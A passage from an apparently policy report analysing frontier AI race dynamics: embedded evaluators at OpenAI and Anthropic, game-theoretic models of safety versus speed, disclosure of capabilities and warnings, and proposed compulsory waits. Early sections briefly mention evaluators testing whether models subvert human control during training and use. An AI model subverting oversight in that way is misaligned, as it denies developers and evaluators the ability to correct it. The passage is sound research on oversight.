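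OpenAI followed in November with narrower arrangements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ a good deal.

Six people from Apollo Research are working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing and internal use (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

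Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will see at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about such models. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will publicly report which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined.

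METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish findings.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell well short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce agrees that its own access is not employee-like.

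### What evaluators can do about the lag

An evaluator can help a rival learn of a breach sooner without bringing deployment forward. In the worked case, suppose deployment takes one time unit but an evaluator publicly reports any racing 0.25 units after it starts. B can then start racing too, so A's lead is 0.125 instead of 0.5. The value of breaking the agreement falls from 0.410 to 0.377, below the 0.4 from keeping it.

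The news can have this effect only if it reaches the rival. Transluce is banned from publishing its findings about internal-only models, which are the models that a deployment lag hides. The findings will reach OpenAI's board, which may help to make OpenAI safer, but Anthropic and Google won't learn from them how far OpenAI has got.

METR's terms at Anthropic allow more disclosure, but the protection of trade secrets still limits what it can publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Before Anthropic announced METR's access, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported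 that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets.

Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this difficulty because a firm observes only its rival's level of capability, not how to match it. In practice, the details that best prove how fast a company is moving may also help a competitor catch up. If so, fuller disclosure could make an agreement to restrain the race easier to monitor but also speed up the race.

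An evaluator could get round this by publishing its verdict and withholding the evidence. A rival deciding whether to keep its own promise needs a reliable answer to a simple question, such as whether the company has gone faster than agreed, rather than details of how a model was trained. But the rival would have to trust the evaluator, and the parliamentary committee's experience suggests that this may be difficult. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work but declined to give the committee the full report. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. A competitor has a weaker claim than a parliament to see the evidence and more reason to doubt a reassuring summary, although METR takes no payment for its risk assessments.

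To support a pacing agreement, the assessments also have to measure how fast companies are advancing capabilities. OpenAI's initial programme concentrates on alignment and safeguards, which provide evidence of how far safety has advanced. That is useful because real companies disagree about the safety level, which the model assumes every firm can see. But an AI system could pass every alignment test while its developer was racing. METR's proposals in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* come closer to what is needed, since they include measuring how much AI is accelerating capability growth inside a company.

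If evaluators visit for a few months and then write a report, a company that speeds up just after they leave can go undetected until the next report. Tests shortly before a release help even less, because by then the lag between progress and deployment is nearly over. Continuous access with frequent short statements would suit a pacing agreement better than occasional long reports, even if each statement contained much less detail.

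All of this depends on the company's consent. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. A company that planned to race could likewise end an evaluator's access or narrow its scope. Rivals could treat that as evidence of a breach, which would discourage the company from expelling an evaluator, but only if it had promised continuous access. If the access was only for a six-week or four-month pilot, rivals learn nothing from an evaluator's departure.

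Each side's progress also needs to be visible to the other. If A can see B's progress but B can't see A's, B has good reason to keep its promise, but A may not. Anthropic and OpenAI now both have outside evaluators working inside the company, and METR works with both, but neither company can learn much this way about a competitor that doesn't let evaluators in.

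## Not knowing how capable a rival is

When an outside evaluator reports how fast a company is moving, its rivals also learn more about how capable it is. These reports make a pacing agreement easier to enforce, but without an agreement, developers may take more risk once they know how they compare with their rivals. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh studied firms that are unsure whether a rival has stopped. A developer may also be unsure which of them is ahead, even when it knows its rival is still racing.

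### Three states of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

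A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is enmity. A team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1 and doesn't care who wins when e = 0.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and know that A's capability is 1.0 and B's is 0.9. If A chose a safety of 0.5, B could win with a safety of just under 0.4, and it would, because losing is worth nothing to it. A would have to cut its safety in response. This continues until A's safety is 0.1, when B can't win even with no precautions. A then wins, with a 90% chance of disaster.

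With lower enmity, B has something to lose by winning recklessly. Write Δ for the gap in capability and s for A's safety. To overtake A, B must accept a safety slightly below s − Δ. If it lets A win, it expects (1 − e)s. B is indifferent when the two are equal, so A's safety is

s = Δ/e

or 1 if the gap is larger than e.

A team that knows only its own capability x can't respond to the gap between it and its rival. With two teams, Armstrong and colleagues found that such a team chooses a safety of x/(1 + e). If teams don't know their own capability either, both choose µ/(2e). Safety can't exceed 1 in either case. The table applies these formulas to two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1.

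| Capabilities | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Public knowledge of capabilities makes a close race much more dangerous and a lopsided one safe. It raises the average risk because close races are fairly common. When capabilities are private, the main danger is that a weak team wins, which happens only if its rival is weak too. As µ grows, the chance that two teams are close falls in proportion to 1/µ, while the chance that both are weak falls faster, in proportion to 1/µ².

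Lower enmity can make public knowledge safer than private knowledge. When the importance of capability (µ) is 1 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the risk is 56% with private knowledge and 42% with public knowledge. Halving enmity doubles the safety of a leader who knows the capability gap, up to the maximum of 1, but raises the safety of a team that knows only its own capability by just a third. At this level of enmity, private knowledge is safer again once µ exceeds about 1.67.

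The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is 60% if they know nothing and about 67% in the other two cases.

Enmity is also easier to change than a developer's knowledge of its own abilities. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added to the race model a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profit from AI. This makes losing less bad, because the winner keeps less and the loser may approve of the causes that receive the rest. Suppose firms with an enmity of 1 each pledge half of the prize and consider a donation half as bad as a disaster. Their effective enmity falls to 0.67. With a known capability gap of 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the risk of disaster halves. Bova and colleagues found that firms would rarely want to withdraw from the pledge after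 learning each other's capabilities.

### When luck also decides the winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, even the smallest lead guarantees a win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two states still trade safety for performance, which is capability minus safety, but the better performer is only more likely to win. Its chance of winning follows the logistic curve from Abraham's game, with performance in place of risk and m in place of 1/τ. The parameter m is decisiveness, or how reliably a lead in performance wins the race, so a decisive race is like a market with little demand friction. A lead of 0.1 wins 57% of the time at m = 3, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20.

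If two states know they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/(me), capped at 1. At e = 1 this equals 2τ, the same as in the earlier shared-disaster game. The next table gives the solutions for public information at e = 0.9. Its last column shows the limit in which the better performer always wins.

| Known gap in capability | Disaster risk at m = 3 | At m = 6 | If the better performer always wins |
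|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 46% | 44% |
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 0% |

News that a rival is close is much less dangerous when luck plays a large part. At m = 3, a state faces a 26% risk of disaster if it learns that its rival is an equal, compared with 9% if it learns that the rival is far behind. In the most decisive race, disaster is certain in the first case and the race is safe in the second.

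Emery-Xu and colleagues' equations reduce to those of Armstrong and colleagues when the winner is certain. In both models, more enmity means more risk, and states are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. But Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge between bitter rivals, while Emery-Xu and colleagues reported that this depends on decisiveness (m). In their example with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge is riskier when m is above 6 and safer when it is below 6.

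Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that when two states know they are equally capable, they quickly take fewer risks as luck becomes more important, because neither gains much by undercutting the other. When each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes mainly from states that believe they are behind, and these respond more slowly to the growing role of luck. The researchers concluded that capabilities should be public in the early stages of a technology, when nobody knows what will work, but that secrecy is safer near the finish.

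This conclusion seems to rest on a mistake. If µ is almost zero, all states have nearly the same capability and know it, so private and public knowledge should give the same safety. Yet at e = 1 the equations for public knowledge give a safety of 2/m, while the published formula for private knowledge gives only 1.39/m. The formula seems to rely on a step that is valid only if the better performer always wins, and it exaggerates the risk of secrecy when luck matters. The table compares the formula with an approximate numerical solution in which each state makes its best choice against a rival of unknown capability.

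| Decisiveness m | Risk, public knowledge | Risk, private knowledge, published formula | Risk, private knowledge, solved numerically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 28% | 13% |
| 6 | 44% | 43% | 35% |
| No luck | 49% | 49% | 49% |

The published formula reproduces the crossover at 6, but in the numerical solution private knowledge is safer at both 3 and 6. Low decisiveness makes races safer and bad news about a rival less harmful, but it doesn't seem to make openness safer than secrecy in this example. Low enmity is a better reason for openness, because it makes openness safer than secrecy even when the better performer always wins.

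A known gap in capability may also be less reassuring than either model implies. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk* assumes, at least in its basic version, that a rival can do harm only by winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise that work, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A desperate laggard may deploy something dangerous because it is far behind.

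### Mistaken beliefs about a rival

Emery-Xu and colleagues support their argument with historical cases. The United States hurried its satellite programme after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, which they treat as a close race in which the rivals' capabilities were public knowledge. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and so avoided provoking a race. Most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of trying to catch up.

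The fourth case is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built up its own as fast as it could. By 1961, when the United States learned the actual size of the Soviet arsenal, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

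Four cases chosen to illustrate a model can't test it, and the missile race doesn't quite fit. States in the model are uncertain about their rivals but aren't wrong on average, whereas American planners were badly wrong. Mistaken fear of a German bomb also drove much of the Manhattan Project, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several of the project's scientists came to blame its lack of caution on such misjudgements. It adds that Western observers have at times overestimated Chinese progress in AI.

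Correcting a mistake of this kind can matter more than choosing between secrecy and openness. In the lopsided race in the earlier table, the leader has a capability of 1.6 and its rival 0.4. If the leader knows the gap, it can choose full safety and still win. If it wrongly believes that its rival's capability is 1.5, it chooses a safety of 0.1 and accepts a 90% chance of disaster to beat a competitor that is far behind. The rival may have encouraged the mistake. A credible outside estimate would help, but a company's boasts about its own progress could do harm even if nobody fully believes them.

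### What a competitor learns from a safety warning

A developer can also reveal its progress without meaning to. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the flaws. The warning helped defenders, but it also showed competitors that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws.

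*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this dilemma. Laboratory A finds verifiable evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it as a warning. A also knows whether it has reached an important technical milestone, but the warning doesn't include this information. Laboratory B sees the warning and decides whether to bring forward its next big research investment.

B learns from a warning that the danger is real, which makes rushing less attractive because an accident would hurt B too. B also learns that A is probably further ahead than B had thought, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. This makes rushing more attractive if B can still catch up. In Ding's model, warnings lead B to speed up at least some of the time if the second effect would outweigh the first for a dangerous finding picked at random.

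In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with a dangerous finding have reached the milestone, compared with 10% of those without one. Speeding up once the danger is confirmed takes 6 from B's payoff, and adds 10 if A has reached the milestone, so it is worthwhile if B thinks A is at least 60% likely to have done so. A warning is worth 4 to A before subtracting the cost of preparing it, and that cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If B speeds up, A loses 3 if it has reached the milestone and 1 if it hasn't.

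If B always sped up after a warning, an advanced laboratory would gain only 1 by warning and a less advanced one would gain 3, so advanced laboratories would keep quiet much more often. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and B would do better to ignore warnings. But if B never sped up, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and B would want to react. In equilibrium, B speeds up after 61% of warnings. At that rate, 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which leaves B indifferent between speeding up and not.

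Warnings can still make everyone safer. Ding proved that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk if A's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. A bears the burden of preparing the warning and the loss from B's response, so it would stay silent unless the benefit to defenders outweighed the danger from a faster rival. This result does not hold if the warning protects A's customers while B's rush endangers other people.

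It can also fail if someone pays A to speak. The first four rows of the table use Ding's example with public warnings only. The last row adds a confidential channel that lets A alert some defenders without B noticing.

| Outside reward for warning | B speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
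| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with confidential channel | 8% | −0.159 |

A moderate reward leads laboratories to share useful warnings they would otherwise have withheld. A large reward also draws more warnings from advanced laboratories. B then reacts more often, and the harm eventually exceeds the benefit. The number and quality of warnings improve throughout, so an official who looked only at those would miss the harm.

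The confidential channel works better, although each confidential report provides only two-thirds as much protection as a public warning. An advanced laboratory gives up just 0.25 by reporting confidentially and avoids the loss of 3 it would suffer if B sped up. If B reacted to more than one in twelve public warnings, advanced laboratories would stop issuing them, and B would then have no reason to react. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report use the channel, but it also makes public warnings safer for the rest.

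A confidential channel alone would prevent B from reacting at all, if nothing leaked. With the same values, it would cut accident risk by 0.125 points, which is better than public warnings alone but not as good as using both. However, fewer defenders can act when everything is kept secret.

There is little evidence that competitors behave like this. OpenAI expanded its programme for giving cybersecurity defenders access to its models after Anthropic's announcement, but the programme had existed since February, and Ding accepts that the public record can't show whether Anthropic influenced OpenAI. Anthropic had also published benchmark results alongside the warning, so competitors didn't have to guess how good the model was. OpenAI has said it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough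 elsewhere. This shows that news of progress can speed up a rival, though the rumours were not a safety warning.

News of a lead can also discourage competitors. Ding's result requires a lead that B could still overcome, and B would invest less if the lead looked unbeatable. Developers may therefore announce some breakthroughs to deter rivals. Kocourek, in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, found that a firm has an incentive to do this only if its rival has not revealed a breakthrough and the research is costly. The top AI company changes every few months, so rivals probably see few leads as unbeatable.

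### What to share, with whom and when

Developers should be most careful about sharing the methods behind a more capable model. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compared phases of innovation competitions when entrants could see the best solutions with phases when they couldn't. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records over the same interval. Sharing methods also brings competitors closer, which is dangerous in both capability models.

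*The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), the leader has an incentive to offer such a deal if the two are not too close in capability. The time to negotiate is therefore while one side is clearly ahead. The pact also requires each side to know roughly how large the gap is.

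Whether to reveal a developer's progress depends on whether there is an agreement to enforce. Without an agreement, telling evenly matched and hostile competitors that they are level is likely to make them take more risk. But competitors who have an agreement need regular news of each other's progress to check that everyone is keeping to it. *Racing to the Precipice* and its successor leave out agreements, so their warnings about openness don't apply to an agreement that competitors would otherwise break in secret.

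Developers have to agree in advance on a rule for such disclosure. If they revealed their progress only when the gap was wide, competitors would soon take silence to mean that the race was close. Requiring both sides to report to the same outside evaluator on fixed dates would avoid this, and the reporting could start when the agreement takes effect.

Evidence of a specific danger should go first to the people who can do something about it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed a coordinator in the US government that would collect reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass them to defenders, who would then have as much time as possible before the information became public. This resembles how security researchers report software flaws and is close to the channel in Ding's model.

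But the proposal would also give other AI developers an overview of the reported capabilities so they could prepare countermeasures. Ding's confidential channel slows the race only because the rival doesn't see the report. A coordinator could reduce this conflict by telling competitors what to defend against without revealing which company found the danger, when it did so, or how capable its model is. With only a handful of companies at the frontier, however, a competitor might easily guess the source.

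## Slow responses and compulsory waits

A developer decides both how much care to take with a system and when to release it. In a race to release first, firms that can't react to each other may release later and earn more than firms that react at once, even though slow reactions make it harder to agree to stop.

### Why fast reactions bring releases forward

Economists first studied response times in models of technology adoption, where waiting makes a new technology cheaper to introduce but may let a rival introduce it first. Reinganum (1981), in *On the Diffusion of New Technology*, assumed that each firm commits to an adoption date at the start, as if it never received news of its rival. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let firms see each other's moves and respond immediately.

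In an illustrative example, two AI developers discount the future at 10% a year and earn nothing until they release a product. A firm alone on the market earns 10 a year, and two firms earn 5 each. Releasing an unfinished product would cost 100 today, but this cost falls to 100e^(−0.4t) after t years of further work.

Suppose the firms commit to release dates. By waiting, the first firm gives up 10 a year but saves 50e^(−0.4t) a year, partly because the cost is falling and partly because it pays later. These amounts are equal after 4.0 years, so it releases then. The second firm can earn only 5 a year, so it waits until year 5.8.

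If the firms can respond immediately, the one that planned to be second can release just before year 4 and become first. Its rival then does best to wait until year 5.8. The rival could have kept first place only by releasing even earlier, and each firm has the same reason to release before the other until the first release comes at year 2.7. Rushing that much reduces the benefit of going first so far that it is worth no more than going second.

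| | First release | Second release | Payoff of first firm | Payoff of second firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed dates | Year 4.0 | Year 5.8 | 25.4 | 22.5 |
| Immediate response | Year 2.7 | Year 5.8 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

Immediate response leads to an earlier first release and a lower joint payoff. The second firm loses nothing here because it had no earlier product. If it had one, the earlier release would take some of its customers sooner, and it would lose too.

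Fast reactions can also prevent a rush. Suppose each firm already earns 5 a year from an older product. A firm that upgrades alone earns 8 a year while its rival earns 4, and both earn 6 once both have upgraded. The cost of upgrading starts at 20 and falls at the same rate as before. If the firms commit to their upgrade dates in advance, they get 54.4 and 53.3. If they can respond immediately, one equilibrium is still a rush, in which the first upgrade comes after one year and both get 51.7. But in another, both wait until year 5.8 to upgrade and get 54.5 each. A firm that upgraded earlier would get at most 54.4, because its rival would follow too soon. Fudenberg and Tirole proved that late joint adoption is an equilibrium whenever the gain from being first is small enough.

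The effect of a fast reaction therefore depends on what the rival does. In the first example, the rival responds to an early release by settling for second place, which rewards the firm that rushed. In the second, the rival soon catches up, which removes most of the reward. An agreement to stop also needs fast reactions, because a firm that stops wants its rival to notice and stop too.

### Rushing and holding back

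*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds uncertainty about whether a product is safe. In the model, each of two firms can deploy an AI system now or test it privately for one period before deciding. Deployment shows whether a system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one after the first period. A firm that deploys a safe system first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

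Suppose a safe system earns 1 per period for a firm alone in the market, an unsafe one costs it 1 in liability, and each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe. Private tests are perfect, so the firms would jointly do best to wait. A firm that deploys immediately expects to lose 0.10 if it deploys alone, or 0.05 if both firms deploy. But a firm that deploys first can expect a larger market share later if both systems turn out to be safe. The table gives the share the first firm must keep for a rush to become possible or certain, calculated from Choi and colleagues' formulas.

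| Relation between the two systems' risks | Rush possible above | Rush certain above |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 75% | 99% |
| Halfway between | 65% | 81% |
| Identical | 61% | 72% |

Between the two thresholds, each firm deploys early only if it expects the other to, so fear of missing out can cause a rush that neither wants. A rush is more likely when the firms' systems are similar, because if one system is safe, the other is more likely to be safe too. A firm with a safe system is then more likely to face a competitor later, which makes a head start worth more.

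The opposite problem arises when tests are poor and the systems are alike. Suppose there is a 60% chance that both systems are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. Tests catch 70% of unsafe systems, and the first firm keeps 60% of the market. A firm that deploys alone expects to earn 0.04, while a rival that waits to see the result expects 0.16. If both wait and rely on their own tests, each expects 0.047. Neither wants to go first, although their combined expected earnings would be 0.20 if one did, compared with 0.09 if neither did.

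Firms shift from rushing to holding back as the chance of an unsafe system rises. If earnings equal liability, both periods count equally, and the first firm keeps 70% of the market, firms may rush when that chance is between 50% and 58%. Between 58% and 73% they may hold back too long, and above 73% they wait whether or not they compete.

"Too long" here refers only to the firms' joint profit. Choi and colleagues showed that if an unsafe system would harm society enough, it is better for neither firm to deploy early, unless later periods count for much more than the present. Holding back would then protect the public. Letting a rival go first makes sense only if the rival's failure is survivable, because a firm can't learn from a mistake that destroys both of them.

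These results complicate the case for demand friction. In Abraham's game, customers who barely notice small differences in quality reduce the reward for taking risks. But customers who stay with the first product they adopt increase the reward for releasing early, and Choi and colleagues list switching costs among the reasons an early product keeps its customers. Being first probably has little lasting value on OpenRouter, where leading models lose their share within months, but more among businesses that build whole systems around one model.

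### A disaster that waiting can't avoid

In a race with shared disaster, a side that waits can still suffer from its rival's failure. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studied two sides that compete to deploy the first artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do any intellectual work that people can. Let p be the chance that it works, V the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying it, and D the loss to each side if it fails. If the winner takes everything, the side that deploys first gets

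pV − (1 − p)D − I

and the other gets −(1 − p)D. The expected disaster is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a side compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever V is above I/p. But deploying is worthwhile in itself only when V is above

(I + (1 − p)D)/p

Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If p is 80% and I is 10, it runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when D is 100, and from 12.5 to 262.5 when D is 1,000. Tan concludes that greater danger doesn't deter the race and only widens the range in which both sides deploy at an expected loss.

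That conclusion holds only if each side is sure the other is about to deploy. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default, which leaves out the outcome in which neither side deploys and both get 0. If V is 30 and D is 100, going first is worth −6 and going second −20, so a side that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which both sides can hold back if they trust each other to do so.

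As the danger grows, each side also needs less trust that its rival will hold back. If a side that decides to deploy always gets there first, then with D at 100, holding back is better when the side thinks its rival is more than 70% likely to do the same. With D at 1,000, the threshold falls to 7%. A larger shared disaster can therefore make restraint easier, provided that restraint by both sides prevents it.

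Overconfidence is harder to deal with. Tan points out that a side that thinks it is the safer developer has an extra reason to go first, because it expects to prevent a disaster that its rival might cause. If it puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, the trust it needs at D = 1,000 rises from 7% to 38%. If both sides think this way, each may race to stop the other from causing a disaster.

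### What a compulsory wait can buy

A compulsory wait reduces danger if safety work continues during it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With its illustrative settings, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%.

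At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, reduces the chance to 40%. Both figures rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, rather than on findings. The model uses the second figure to set how quickly safety research reduces the risk. The figures below for shorter pauses were calculated for this report with the same formula.

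| Single pause at the start | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 14 days | 74% |
| 60 days | 69% |
| 90 days | 66% |
| 12 months | 40% |

These figures assume that computing power also stops growing during the pause. If developers kept installing chips, they would advance faster afterwards, which would undo part of the pause's benefit. If safety research taught them nothing, slowing down would make matters worse in this model, because people would spend longer exposed to dangerous systems already in use.

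A wait before release could also give firms a reason to stop improving their products too early. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, considered a rule under which a firm announces that its model is ready and then waits a fixed time before releasing it. The firm can't improve the model during the wait, just as a drug company can't reformulate a drug under review. Qi concluded that firms would announce earlier by the length of the wait, and so release worse models on the same date as they would have without the rule.

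This doesn't follow from Qi's payoff formula. An equal wait for every firm delays all revenue by the same amount of time, so it reduces the value of going first and of going second by the same proportion. The firms therefore announce their models when they would otherwise have released them, and the same models come out later. The wait doesn't backfire, but it helps only if people outside the product team use the time, for example to find flaws or prepare defences.

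Qi's alternative is a minimum quality standard, which regulates the model itself. Suppose quality rises towards a maximum as 1 − e^(−t) after t years, firms discount at 10% a year, and the first to release gets 60% of the market. A lone firm would release after 2.4 years, at 91% of maximum quality. In a race, the first release would come after about 0.7 years, at 51%. A standard could forbid such an early release if regulators could define the quality required. Qi notes that European standard-setters have repeatedly missed their deadlines under the EU's AI Act, and that a vague standard may do little more than delay releases.

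A ban on releases before a fixed date has a different weakness, which is that it can lead firms to release at the same time. If a government banned releases before year 4.0 in the first example, the firms couldn't rush to release in year 2.7, but each would want to be first on the opening day. Fudenberg and Tirole's method for handling such moments gives about a 37% chance that both would release at once. If they did, each would get 20.1, less than it would get by waiting to be second. Outside testers and defenders would also have to examine several new systems at once.

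### One firm's wait and everyone's

If one developer alone slows down, its rivals can keep going. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares a common limit with a limit on one lab, starting from three labs that each put half of their computing power into capability research. The common limit that is best for the labs themselves would cut that share to 0.06% and lengthen the dangerous period from 18 to 69 months, but lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If only one lab adopts the same limit, the other two cut their share to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This is about 27% of the reduction that the common limit achieves.

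A binding promise by one firm can be more useful in a simple release race. If the second firm in the first example could not release before year 5.8, its rival could wait until year 4.0 without fear of losing its place. The second firm would lose nothing, since it would have released then anyway. A promise it could break would not help, because its rival would still fear an early release. An AI developer that agrees to go second may lose much more than this firm if the leader can use its new model to build the next one.

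### The proposals of late 2026

The chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and give oversight to an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. It leaves open whether the law should later require the same steps.

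The accord could still reduce risk. If its audits led all three labs in the model to raise safety work from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, taking computing power away from customers, because safer development makes speed less risky for them. In a letter the same month, the New York State Assembly (2026) asked for something closer to a common pace, a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the labs would negotiate and third parties could verify.

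On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but called for a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it in its own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that the company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

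A compulsory wait before each new AI model can be used would slow progress by less than its length might suggest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such waits with the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers lose little because they keep using the best AI model already cleared, which is only slightly behind the new one. A company that trained new models often would always have one about to finish its wait. Amodei had earlier hoped that pacing might give an extra year or two.

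Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also thought the 14-day commitment was far too short. Häggström assumed that six more generations of models would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly, so 14 days for each would total 12 weeks.

Two legislative proposals would limit development more directly. One is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported in December that it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is as long as the dangerous period lasts in the three-lab model when the labs develop at full speed.

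The other is a California bill, SB 27, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) examined in *Analyzing SB 27*. From April 2027 it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier research. It would also impose a wait, counted from the last change to a model, before a developer could use the model to automate such research. During the wait, the developer could still test the model, use it for safety and security, and sell it to customers. Rivals could therefore still see new models, which a ban on release would hide. But the wait also wouldn't reduce the commercial reward for being ahead.

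### Rivals outside the rule and work out of sight

A rule in one country does not bind developers elsewhere. Qi warns that firms may release early in places without a standard, and the problem is greater if a foreign rival keeps developing AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. A wait of 60 to 90 days avoids most of this dispute because it is so short, but that also means it adds little time for safety work.

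Even within one country, a wait before internal use is hard to enforce because it happens entirely inside the company, whereas the public can see when a model is released. A developer might describe capability research as the testing or security work that SB 27 would allow during the wait. Inspectors would need to see what the model was doing from day to day, so this kind of rule depends heavily on embedded evaluators.

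### Do such rules protect the leaders?

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. An obvious objection is that a leading company is asking for rules that would help it stay ahead. Parekh reported that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. The rise fits that objection, but investors may just have thought that 14 days would cost the company little.

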